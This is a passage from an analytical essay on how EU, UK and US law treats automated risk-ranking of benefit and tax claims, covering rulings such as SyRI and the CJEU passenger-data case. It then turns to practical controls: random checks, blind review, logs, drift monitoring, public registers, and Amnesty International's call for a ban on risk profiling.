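In *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens urged the tax office to produce a plan by 1 December 2025 for testing its selection tools against these conditions. The government told the Tweede Kamer (2025) that the legal standards for automated risk selection were not yet settled.

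### SyRI and the right to private life

A court can also strike down a ranking without deciding whether it counts as a decision. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague did so with SyRI, a Dutch system that linked government records on work, benefits, taxes, debts and housing to find people who might be committing fraud. The ministry issued a risk report on anyone whom the software flagged and a team of analysts judged worth investigating.

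The judges applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. They found that a risk report had a significant effect on the person even if no investigation or penalty followed. According to Pels Rijcken, the government could store the report for two years, participating agencies could use it for up to 20 months, and prosecutors and police could ask about it. The judges saw no need to decide whether the system also met the terms of Article 22 of the GDPR.

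The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a good reason to process personal data, and that the state could use new technology for it. They ruled against the law behind SyRI because the government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so neither they nor anyone else outside the government could check whether the model was sound or whether it discriminated. Discrimination was a practical concern because the government had used SyRI only in poorer neighborhoods.

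Under the ruling, a ranking with better safeguards could still be lawful. An agency that published its indicators, tested them for bias and told people about their risk reports would have a much better chance in court.

### The ruling on airline passengers

The CJEU examined the software itself more closely in June 2022, in case C-817/19. An EU directive requires airlines to send booking data to national police units, which compare every passenger with police databases and a set of risk criteria. A Belgian human-rights group challenged the system, and the court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly.

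The judges noted that in 2018 and 2019, human reviewers had found at least five out of every six passengers flagged by the automated check to be false positives, a precision of at most 17 per cent. They called the number of false positives "fairly substantial". They did not ban the screening because of it, but said that the system's suitability depended essentially on how well the later human review worked.

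They therefore set requirements for that review. A member of staff must examine each match individually before the unit passes it on, using clear and objective criteria so that different reviewers treat similar passengers alike. The unit must keep records that let others check the review. When the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities should prefer the reviewer's result. The criteria themselves must include facts that count in a passenger's favor as well as against them.

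The judges also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria or weights without human intervention or review, because the directive requires criteria to be set in advance. They added that if nobody can tell why a program flagged someone, that person may be unable to challenge the result in court.

Many trained models would pass the first test, including the French family-benefit score, which has fixed weights. The point about opacity could apply more widely. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens relies on it to argue that agencies may not select people using criteria that nobody can properly test, such as the weights in a neural network. It is uncertain whether other courts will agree, because the CJEU was interpreting one directive about air travel. But this part of the ruling rests on the right to an effective remedy, which applies throughout EU law.

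### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead regulates software according to its purpose, so most of its duties apply whether or not an output counts as a decision. It bans a few uses and classes others as high-risk.

| Use | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Assessing eligibility for public benefits, or granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them | High-risk |
| Police assessment of a person's risk of offending, if it doesn't rest on profiling alone | High-risk |
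| Police profiling of people while detecting or investigating crimes | High-risk |
| Assessing the security, health or irregular-migration risk of someone entering the EU | High-risk |
| Scoring people's creditworthiness | High-risk, except for detecting financial fraud |
| Administrative work by tax and customs authorities and financial intelligence units | Not high-risk as law enforcement |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone | Banned |

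Banks' fraud detection mostly falls outside the high-risk rules. Tax offices benefit from the act's preamble, which distinguishes their administrative work from criminal investigation. The same model could therefore be high-risk when a benefit agency uses it to recover €900 but not when a tax office uses it to recover €90,000. The distinction has some logic, because people on low incomes usually depend more on a benefit than taxpayers do on avoiding an audit, though an audit can be at least as intrusive.

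It isn't certain that a ranking for benefit-fraud checks is on the list. An agency could argue that its software only chooses the people whose eligibility its staff will assess. A claimant could answer that the ranking's only purpose is to find benefits to reduce or reclaim. I expect a court would agree with the claimant, but the wording allows both readings.

The act exempts listed systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task and pose no significant risk, such as software that sorts incoming documents. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A risk score for individual claimants is profiling, so calling it preparatory doesn't exempt it, though the same argument might keep a ranking outside Article 22.

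An agency could still avoid the act by keeping its software simple. The act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes those that only carry out rules written by people. A rule of this kind that checks every self-employed claimant whose earnings haven't changed for a year would fall outside the act, even if it treated people unfairly.

The ban on predicting crime has applied since February 2025. A police force may not rank a town's residents by how likely they are to commit burglary using only their age, address and debts. It may use software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime, such as fingerprints at the scene. A benefit score that predicts deliberate fraud could be closer to falling under this ban than one that predicts overpayments of any kind, because overpayments can also result from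 innocent mistakes, such as misreading a form.

### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 of the act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it. Under the article, they should also remain aware of automation bias. A separate provision requires the agency to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

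Article 14 requires measures that make good review possible. An agency could train every reviewer and give them all a "dismiss" button, and still have reviewers who almost never dismiss a flag. The article doesn't set a minimum time per case or require the agency to investigate a sample of dismissed flags.

Public bodies must also assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before they use it. They must keep its logs and generally tell people that they are subject to it. The act adds a right to an explanation, but only for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Nadia would learn that the office used such a system, but if she asked why it had picked her, she would again face the question of whether a ranking counts as a decision.

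### The new dates and the future of Article 22

The high-risk rules for these uses were due to apply in August 2026. EU governments and the European Parliament negotiated a delay that spring, and member states' representatives confirmed the deal on 13 May, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. The National Law Review reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for the listed uses until 2 December 2027. High-risk AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. The original act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply, which may cover some existing rankings.

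In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in the same package as its AI Act amendments. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), the EU separated out the AI Act amendments because their deadline was so close. The data-protection proposals have moved more slowly. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on automated decisions and make them easier.

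Member states also seem to have had doubts. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) went to national delegations in February. It appears to drop the changes to Article 22, according to the *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups that welcomed the move. The draft could change again, but for now agencies have to work with the existing article and the SCHUFA ruling.

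### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, generally lets organizations make significant decisions about people by software alone. They must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and have a human intervene on request. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, remain largely prohibited without human involvement.

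A decision counts as automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. The act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling led to the decision. Ministers can issue regulations that settle particular cases.

A caseworker who receives 400 flags a week has about six minutes for each. If she reads the file, knows why the software flagged it and sometimes closes the case, her involvement could well be meaningful. If she just copies the recommendation into a form, it probably isn't, in which case the safeguards for automated decisions apply to any significant decision that results.

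The act still requires a significant decision, so DWP could argue, as Dutch officials do, that choosing whom to check is not one. British courts may consider SCHUFA, but it doesn't bind them, because the CJEU decided it after the UK left the EU.

### The US memorandum on high-impact AI

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Federal agencies instead follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued on 3 April 2025. It sets minimum practices for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

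For such uses, an agency has to test the software before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it afterwards, train the staff who use it, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt these practices, and are supposed to stop using software that doesn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements for a particular use. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites an inventory, updated in April 2026, in which agencies classed 445 of their 3,611 AI uses as high-impact.

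"Principal basis" raises much the same question as "draws strongly". FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* reports that the Justice Department calls the results of one facial-recognition tool an "investigative lead" and "never grounds for law enforcement actions". An agency could describe a risk ranking the same way, but the definition covers actions as well as decisions, and opening an investigation is an action. If staff open 95 of every 100 investigations because of a rank, the rank seems to be their principal basis.

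The memorandum is an instruction from one part of the government to another, so a claimant generally can't enforce it in court. It also doesn't bind private banks or the states, which run much of the American benefit system.

### Due process begins with a loss

Under the US Constitution, the government may not take away a person's liberty or property without due process of law, and people can enforce this right. The Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that this protection covers welfare payments, so an agency had to offer a hearing before ending them.

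Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), US courts decide how much process someone is owed by weighing three factors: what the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to cause a wrongful loss and how far additional safeguards would reduce that risk, and what those safeguards would cost the government. If an agency stopped payments based on a score with a precision of 30 per cent, that figure would be powerful evidence of the risk of wrongful loss, because 70 per cent of the people flagged would have been flagged wrongly.

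Selection for investigation comes too early to trigger this protection. In *SEC v. Jerry T. O'Brien* (1984), the Court reasoned that an administrative investigation does not itself decide anyone's legal rights. In the United States, Nadia could therefore demand notice and a hearing if the agency tried to cut her benefit, but not if it only asked for her payslips.

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software that went beyond ranking people and automatically found thousands of claimants guilty of fraud. The agency then seized tax refunds and wages, and claimants said they had received no proper notice. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court let their due-process claim go ahead. They had a claim because they had lost money; merely appearing on a list would not have been enough.

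A person who thinks an agency selected her because of her race can also invoke her right to equal protection. She generally has to prove that officials intended to discriminate, and statistics alone rarely prove that. For example, the racial gap in IRS audits is strong evidence of unequal effects but not of intent to discriminate.

### The same ranking under each set of rules

The hypothetical agency described earlier scores a million benefit claims with a trained model and flags 10,000. A reviewer reads each flagged file before an investigator writes to the claimant, and payments continue in the meantime.

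| Rules | Do they cover this ranking? | What they demand |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not, if reviewers really decide and a flag has no other serious effect | On the Dutch authority's reading, checks for discrimination, reviewers who understand the selection, and disclosure |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Probably, because the model profiles people | Risk management, tests of data and accuracy, logs, human oversight, a rights assessment and notice to claimants |
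| UK 2025 act | Probably not, if human involvement is meaningful | General data-protection duties, plus the right to respond and contest if a significant decision is automated |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, if the agency is federal and the ranking is a principal basis for investigations with significant effects | Testing, an impact assessment, monitoring, trained staff, human oversight and appeals |
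| US due process | No | Notice and a chance to be heard before or soon after the agency takes a benefit away |

Now suppose the model, the scores and the 10,000 names are the same, but the agency freezes payment as soon as the software flags a claim, and the reviewer reads the file three weeks later. Article 22 would very probably prohibit the freeze unless a statute allowed it, the UK safeguards would apply, and an American claimant could argue that the agency had taken her property without due process. The AI Act's duties would hardly change. An agency that wants to avoid most of these legal problems therefore has a strong reason to keep paying people until someone has read their files.

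## Testing, records and outside audit

None of these laws sets a minimum precision for a ranking. An agency could probably meet most of its legal duties with software that works only slightly better than random selection, so someone has to measure how well it works. Seven controls can reveal a failing ranking or limit the damage it does.

| Control | Failure it catches | Main cost | Where agencies have used it |
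|---|---|---|---|
| Test against a simple rule and random selection before launch | A score no better than a cheaper method | A few thousand investigations | The IRS compared DIF with its older methods |
| Random share of investigations after launch | Errors below the cut-off | Checks on people nobody suspects | The IRS, CNAF and DWP |
| Blind review | Reviewers who simply follow the score | Extra files to read | The IRS for some corporate returns, DWP for benefit advances |
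| Logs of scores, reasons, overrides and outcomes | Wrong scores, and decisions nobody can reconstruct | Storage and a risk to privacy | Allegheny County, whose records exposed its faulty scores |
| Checks for drift | A score that gets worse over time | Little, if the agency keeps logs | DWP found its advances model doing worse than expected for older people |
| Published error rates | Faults the agency knows about and tolerates | Embarrassment, and perhaps some help to fraudsters | DWP, in part |
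| Stated condition for switching off | A failing tool that stays in use | A fallback method that staff can use at once | US federal agencies, for missing safeguards but not for poor results |

### Tests before launch

Before an agency relies on a score, it can draw up three lists of equal length: the people with the highest scores, people who meet a simple rule, and people picked at random. Investigators then examine all three without knowing which list a case came from. Comparing the score's results with the random list shows whether it beats chance, and comparing them with the simple rule shows whether the agency needs a trained model. If the score has a lift of 10, meaning it finds ten times as many cases as random selection, but checking everyone with large business losses has a lift of 12, the score is not worth buying.

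The agency needs about 1,250 cases from each list to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between a precision of 30 per cent and one of 25 per cent. It can save some work where the lists overlap, because a person on both adds equally to each and so doesn't help to tell them apart.

An agency that already makes random checks can run a cheaper test by scoring those old cases and counting how many of the top scorers had errors. This works less well when the list of top scorers is short. With 12,900 random checks, about as many as DWP makes on benefit claims in a year, only 129 cases would fall in the top 1 per cent. If 30 per cent of those had errors, the true rate for top scorers could be eight points higher or lower.

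Institutions also have to act on test results. Rotterdam's own evaluation found its welfare model only marginally more accurate than random selection, according to Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026). The city investigated roughly the 1,000 highest-ranked recipients each year.

### What 1,000 random checks can show

After launch, an agency can set aside a small share of its investigations for people chosen by chance. In the worked example of a million claims, 2 per cent contain an error, so 1,000 random checks would find about 20. The margin of error is roughly:

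margin = 1.96 × √(error rate × (1 − error rate) ÷ number of checks)

If 1,000 checks find an error rate of 2 per cent, the margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1.1 to 2.9 per cent. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 samples. The agency needs four times as many checks to halve the interval, so 4,000 would narrow it to between 1.6 and 2.4 per cent. The total number of claims hardly affects the margin, so a country with ten million claims needs about as many checks as one with a million.

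Even the smaller sample is enough to show that the invented agency's score clearly beats chance, since its flags had a precision of 30 per cent, far above 2.9 per cent. The lift is less certain and could be anywhere from about 10 to 27.

The agency can also limit the sample to the 990,000 claims below the cut-off, which contain 17,000 errors. It would find about 17 errors in 1,000 checks and could infer that it was missing between 9,000 and 25,000 errors in total. Since it catches 3,000 by using the score, its recall would be between 11 and 25 per cent.

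Suppose the agency makes room for the sample by dropping the last 1,000 claims on its ranked list, which contain 200 errors. The sample contains about 20 errors, so the agency finds about 180 fewer a year, or 6 per cent of its total. It also investigates about 980 people whose claims contain no error, compared with 800 among the claims it dropped. That seems reasonable when an investigation means sending in some payslips. Home visits to randomly chosen families to look for child abuse would be much harder to justify.

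The results also depend on how staff do the checks. Investigators who know that a case came from the random sample may check it less thoroughly, which would make the score seem better than it is.

### What the sample can say about subgroups

A sample large enough for the whole population is often too small for the groups within it. If a tenth of claimants are recent migrants, 1,000 random checks will include about 100 of them. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the agency would expect to find two errors but would have a 13 per cent chance of finding none. Even if it found none, the group's true error rate could still be almost 3 per cent.

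The agency needs about 1,140 random checks in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 4 per cent and 2 per cent. A purely random sample would need more than 11,000 claims to include that many recent migrants. The agency could instead check extra claims from recent migrants, but it would then be investigating more than 1,000 of them, nearly all blameless, to test whether it treats migrants fairly. It could spread the checks over several years.

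It is easier to measure how often the software wrongly flags people in each group. If the agency wrongly flagged 1,400 people in a group of 100,000, and between 1 and 4 per cent of the group made errors, then 96,000 to 99,000 people made none and the false-positive rate is between 1.4 and 1.5 per cent. This is about twice the average of 0.7 per cent. The agency can estimate this rate from its logs if it knows who belongs to the group. It needs the random sample only to find out whether the group also makes more errors. Neither figure can show why the group differs from the average.

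### Blind review, logs and drift

Blind review can measure how much the score influences reviewers. The agency randomly divides similar files between reviewers who see the score and reviewers who don't. If those who see it refer 55 per cent of their files and the others refer 40 per cent, the score accounts for most or all of the 15-point difference, provided the groups are large enough. A useful score should influence reviewers, so the agency also has to investigate some files from both groups to learn whose choices were better.

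Hiding the risk score from reviewers achieves little if they receive only flagged files, because they know that everyone in the pile scored high. The agency has to mix in some low-scoring files, as DWP does with requests for benefit advances. At six minutes a file, reading 1,000 extra files would take a reviewer 100 hours.

Most of the other controls depend on logs. The agency should record the details an office needs to explain a flag to someone like Nadia, along with what the reviewer did and what the investigator found. It also needs to keep scores for the people it did not flag, or at least for a sample of them. Otherwise it can't work out what share of each group it flags, or what would have happened with a different cut-off.

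The audit log of a risk-ranking system is also a list of suspicions about people, most of whom have done nothing wrong. In Chicago, any sworn officer could look up a person's risk score. An agency can reduce the danger of misuse by keeping the audit log apart from caseworkers' files, limiting who can open it, and deleting names once the period for complaints has passed.

Drift is a gradual change that makes a score less accurate. If the minimum wage rises, thousands of people's wages will jump in the same month, and a model that treats a jump as a warning sign will raise all their scores. An agency with a fixed cut-off would see many more flags than usual, but one that always takes the top 10,000 would see nothing unusual because its list would stay the same length.

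An agency that ranks people by risk should compare the scores and the main inputs from month to month, which takes almost no staff time. It should also track precision, the share of flagged cases that investigators confirm. If investigators close 800 flagged cases a month, a fall in precision from 30 to 25 per cent stands out in a single month, but with 50 cases a month it could easily be chance. Because investigations take time to finish, the fall may not show up until months after the problem begins.

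Staff cuts can make drift harder to correct. IRS officials told GAO that with fewer enforcement staff, the agency would conduct fewer audits and might lack the results it needs to retrain its models when a new tax law changes how people behave.

### Publishing results and deciding when to stop

If an agency publishes its model's precision alongside the error rate from its random checks, anyone can calculate the lift. If it also publishes the range for recall and the wrong flags in each group, outsiders have most of what they need to judge the ranking. The figures DWP published on its advances model aren't enough to work out how many genuine applicants in each group the model refers.

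An agency that publishes its test results still has to decide when a tool is too bad to keep. Managers who have paid for software and announced its benefits have reasons to keep using it despite poor results. They can limit that temptation by setting a condition for stopping before launch. For instance, the agency might commit to stop ranking claims if the lift stays below 2 for six months, or if the score wrongly flags any group at more than twice the average rate and nobody can justify the difference.

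Chance alone can trigger these stopping conditions. If the agency tests 20 groups, and each test is independent and has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. If one group's result breaches the limit, the agency should therefore test a larger sample before ending the program. The condition must also state who decides to end the program and how staff will choose cases immediately afterwards. Amsterdam had no tested alternative ready when it stopped its pilot.

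### What the US tax agency left off its list

An outside auditor first has to know which tools exist. GAO counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, up from ten in August 2022. Of these, 65 were withheld from the public as sensitive or as research, and a supplement by GAO (2026) gives details of 57 others. Forty-three of the 126 uses were for tax compliance and fraud detection, and 18 of those were already in operation.

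Criminal investigators had several AI tools that gather information online to help build cases, but even the internal list included none of them. The officials told GAO that the rules on commercial tools had been unclear and that listing the tools could have revealed information to people outside law enforcement. They planned to add seven tools to the list. The need for secrecy is a fair reason to keep details from the public, but the agency could list such tools internally in general terms, as GAO suggested.

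GAO found at least one fault in 62 of the entries that did appear, and more than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit. An auditor will struggle to show that a tool failed if nobody wrote down what it was for.

One entry covered a model that the IRS had built to select returns for research audits. Two other units were also using it to find noncompliance. GAO wanted separate entries because the units deal with different taxpayers. The IRS disagreed, saying that all the uses had a similar goal. GAO's view is more convincing, since good results with one set of taxpayers don't show that the model works for another.

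The IRS also lost many of the people who could have fixed these problems. Between January and May 2025, its main research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who supported AI, about a tenth of the unit's staff. The team that oversees AI lost more than three-quarters of its people and stopped checking the quality of entries. In March the agency suspended central reviews of individual tools, citing changes in federal guidance. A February 2026 policy restored expert review for high-impact uses.

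The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, which include a plan for the missing skills and better checks on the inventory. Auditors could use an accurate inventory to identify what to test, but not to determine whether the models choose better cases than the older methods. TIGTA found that the IRS had no adequate way to determine that.

### How complete public registers are

Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analyzed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the government's more than 200 organizations. Some of the others may have no AI to report, so their absence doesn't prove that the register is missing tools.

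Canada's immigration department has used software called Chinook to process visa and permit applications, but the register has no entry under that name. Das and colleagues acknowledge that it may be listed under another name, but an applicant who searched for "Chinook" would not find it.

The register lists a tool called Fuzzy Search, which the border agency uses to flag high-risk travelers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. The entry gives almost no information about how officers review the tool's flags. A traveler couldn't tell from it whether a flag leads to a second look at a passport or an automatic search.

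Das and colleagues studied only descriptions of the software, so they can't say how well any of it works. They cite a separate count of 303 automated government tools in Canada. Only 4 per cent of these had a publicly available assessment, even though federal policy requires agencies to assess automated decision systems and publish the results.

Registers in the UK and the Netherlands also have faults. For example, DWP's record for its advances model is missing 17 fields, and Amsterdam's entry still contains praise for Smart Check. Some Dutch public bodies were still working out which selection tools they had, so any national register that relies on their reports is probably incomplete.

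Measuring a register's completeness requires a separate list of tools, which an outsider could compile from contracts, court cases and news reports. If 60 of 100 tools on that list have entries in the register, it probably covers about 60 per cent of tools of that kind. Agencies could do the same check with their own contracts. IRS procurement officials had not done so by May 2025, although one who had tried keyword searches told GAO that the approach was feasible.

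### Who can get the data and who can stop a tool

Outsiders differ in what they can see and what they can do about it.

| Who | How they get data | What they can do to a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general | A legal right to the records of the agency they oversee | Recommend changes and publish findings |
| Audit offices | A legal right to records across government | Recommend changes and report to the legislature |
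| Data-protection authorities in the EU | Orders to public bodies and companies to hand over information | Fine the organization or ban the processing |
| Journalists and campaigners | Records requests, leaks and voluntary cooperation | Publish, and help people who want to sue |

Inspectors general and audit offices usually have the most access, including to confidential tax data, but they can't shut a system down. The IRS can agree with a recommendation and then not carry it out because it lacks staff. Auditors' access also helps little if the agency never had the evidence. Chicago's police, for example, had no copy of their own risk model to hand over.

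A data-protection authority can order an agency to stop, but it depends heavily on information from the agency, some of which was wrong in the Dutch benefits case. These authorities also focus on whether the use of personal data is lawful, so a ranking that wastes investigators' time without breaking the law is more a matter for an audit office.

Journalists have no right to confidential records, so they sometimes rely on luck. Rotterdam accidentally gave reporters the source code of its welfare model, according to Amnesty International. Amnesty International UK reports that researchers got partial access to four of the up to 60 models that Danish benefit authorities use to detect fraud. Researchers can find a serious problem in a sample that small, but they can't tell how common it is across all the models.

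Publicity can still lead a government to suspend a system. Sweden suspended a benefit-fraud system in November 2025 after outside investigations, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026). Courts can also stop a tool, as a Dutch court did with SyRI, but only after someone has learned enough about it to sue.

Banks are harder for most of these outsiders to examine, because freedom-of-information laws generally don't cover private companies and reports of suspicious activity are secret. Bank supervisors have access, so customers depend on them to ask how many alerts a model wrongly closes.

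### Amnesty's call for a ban

In June 2026, Amnesty International argued that no amount of oversight is enough in some fields. It wants states to prohibit risk profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security, whether a trained model or a handwritten rule produces the result, and even if a person makes the final decision. It also wants states to ban the development and sale of such systems, and authorities to stop using the systems until these laws are passed.

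The proposal would let agencies investigate based on concrete evidence about an individual. A mismatch between Nadia's declared wages and her employer's records would presumably qualify, but wages that vary from month to month would not. Amnesty proposes safeguards rather than a ban for fraud detection in the financial sector. It doesn't name taxation among the three prohibited fields, so ordinary audits seem to fall outside the ban. It is less clear whether the ban would cover audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit that people claim on a tax return.

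Amnesty International surveyed 133 peer-reviewed publications and concluded that models can't reliably predict crime or benefit fraud. It cites a 2020 project in which hundreds of researchers used 15 years of data to try to predict six outcomes in families' lives, such as eviction. None of their models was accurate. Amnesty's *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026) adds that good enough data for predicting fraud or crime "does not and will never exist".

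This objection is stronger against police forecasts than against checks on benefit claims. A claim form is already right or wrong, whereas an eviction years from now depends on events that haven't happened yet. A score can also produce a better list than random selection without being accurate about each person. The French family-benefit score found debts at a little over twice the rate of random checks, which is a modest improvement but probably of some value.

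Amnesty has a better argument when it calls the comparison with random selection a shallow measure of effectiveness. A higher detection rate doesn't show that fraud has fallen, or that the gain justifies the burden on the people an agency selects. Someone who resembles past offenders becomes a suspect before a reviewer opens the file, without having done anything suspicious. Better statistics would not answer that objection, because it applies even to an accurate score.

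Amnesty also rejects the idea that random checks can prove a profile fair. Random selection corrects for an agency's history of checking the same groups, but not for the less stable work, more complicated households and harder forms that some groups have to deal with. A random sample would show that these groups make more errors, and the agency could then cite that result to justify checking them more. The sample still gives a better estimate of error rates than old investigations do, but it can't determine whether it is fair to check some groups more because their error rates are higher.

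### What a ban would cost

Amnesty suggests simpler rules, better help for claimants and well-designed random checks as alternatives. Simpler rules prevent errors without making anyone a suspect. If Nadia had to report her income four times a year instead of 12, her chance of making at least one mistake would fall from 22 to 8 per cent, assuming the same risk each time.

The lower the base rate, the more investigations random checks need to find a given number of errors. In the worked example, finding 3,000 errors by chance would take 150,000 investigations instead of 10,000. At the French base rate of 18 per cent, it would take only about 16,700, so a ban would add far fewer investigations there.

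Agencies have mostly defended their systems individually. Scottish Legal News' *New report finds mass surveillance and discrimination in automated welfare state* says Denmark's benefits agency rejected Amnesty's earlier claim that the agency's fraud detection probably fell under the EU's ban on social scoring. Amnesty said the agency had not sufficiently explained why. CNAF and DWP have each defended a score by comparing it with random selection.

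The agencies' best argument for keeping risk scores is that someone still has to choose whom to investigate. An office that gave up its score could end up relying more on tip-offs motivated by grudges, since a tip-off from a former partner might count as evidence about an individual. This is a good reason to test the alternatives as carefully as the score, but it doesn't justify keeping any particular score.

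### Ranking only under certain conditions

One option between a ban and general permission is to let an agency rank people only if selection does little harm to an innocent person and the agency can measure its errors. The Dutch organization Algorithm Audit takes a related approach by testing each criterion in a profile. According to Amnesty International, Algorithm Audit reviewed the criteria used by DUO, the student-grant agency, and found no statistical support for using a student's age or type of education. Distance from the parents' home did help to predict misuse, but Algorithm Audit still considered it inappropriate because it is closely linked to migration background. Amnesty argues that the criteria should have been rejected without any statistical testing because DUO had no record of why it chose them.

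The two conditions would allow a benefit office to rank claims if it kept paying people, asked only for documents it didn't already have and made regular random checks. The Dutch childcare model would have failed because selection could leave a new applicant without money for months, and Chicago's list would have met neither condition. Banks could hardly meet the second, because they rarely learn which payments were criminal.

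The position leaves room for abuse, because the agency would have an interest in understating the burden its investigations place on claimants. Claimants or an outside auditor should estimate that burden, including the hours people spend looking for papers and the effect of repeated checks.

Child protection is a harder case. A strict version of the rule would forbid the score in the Colorado trial, because an investigation is frightening for an innocent family and nobody can measure all the abuse that goes unreported. Yet children there had fewer hospital visits for injuries when teams could see the score. A looser version of the rule could allow an exception when a randomized trial shows that a score protects people. The Colorado county had such evidence, but Chicago's police put nearly 400,000 people on their list without it.
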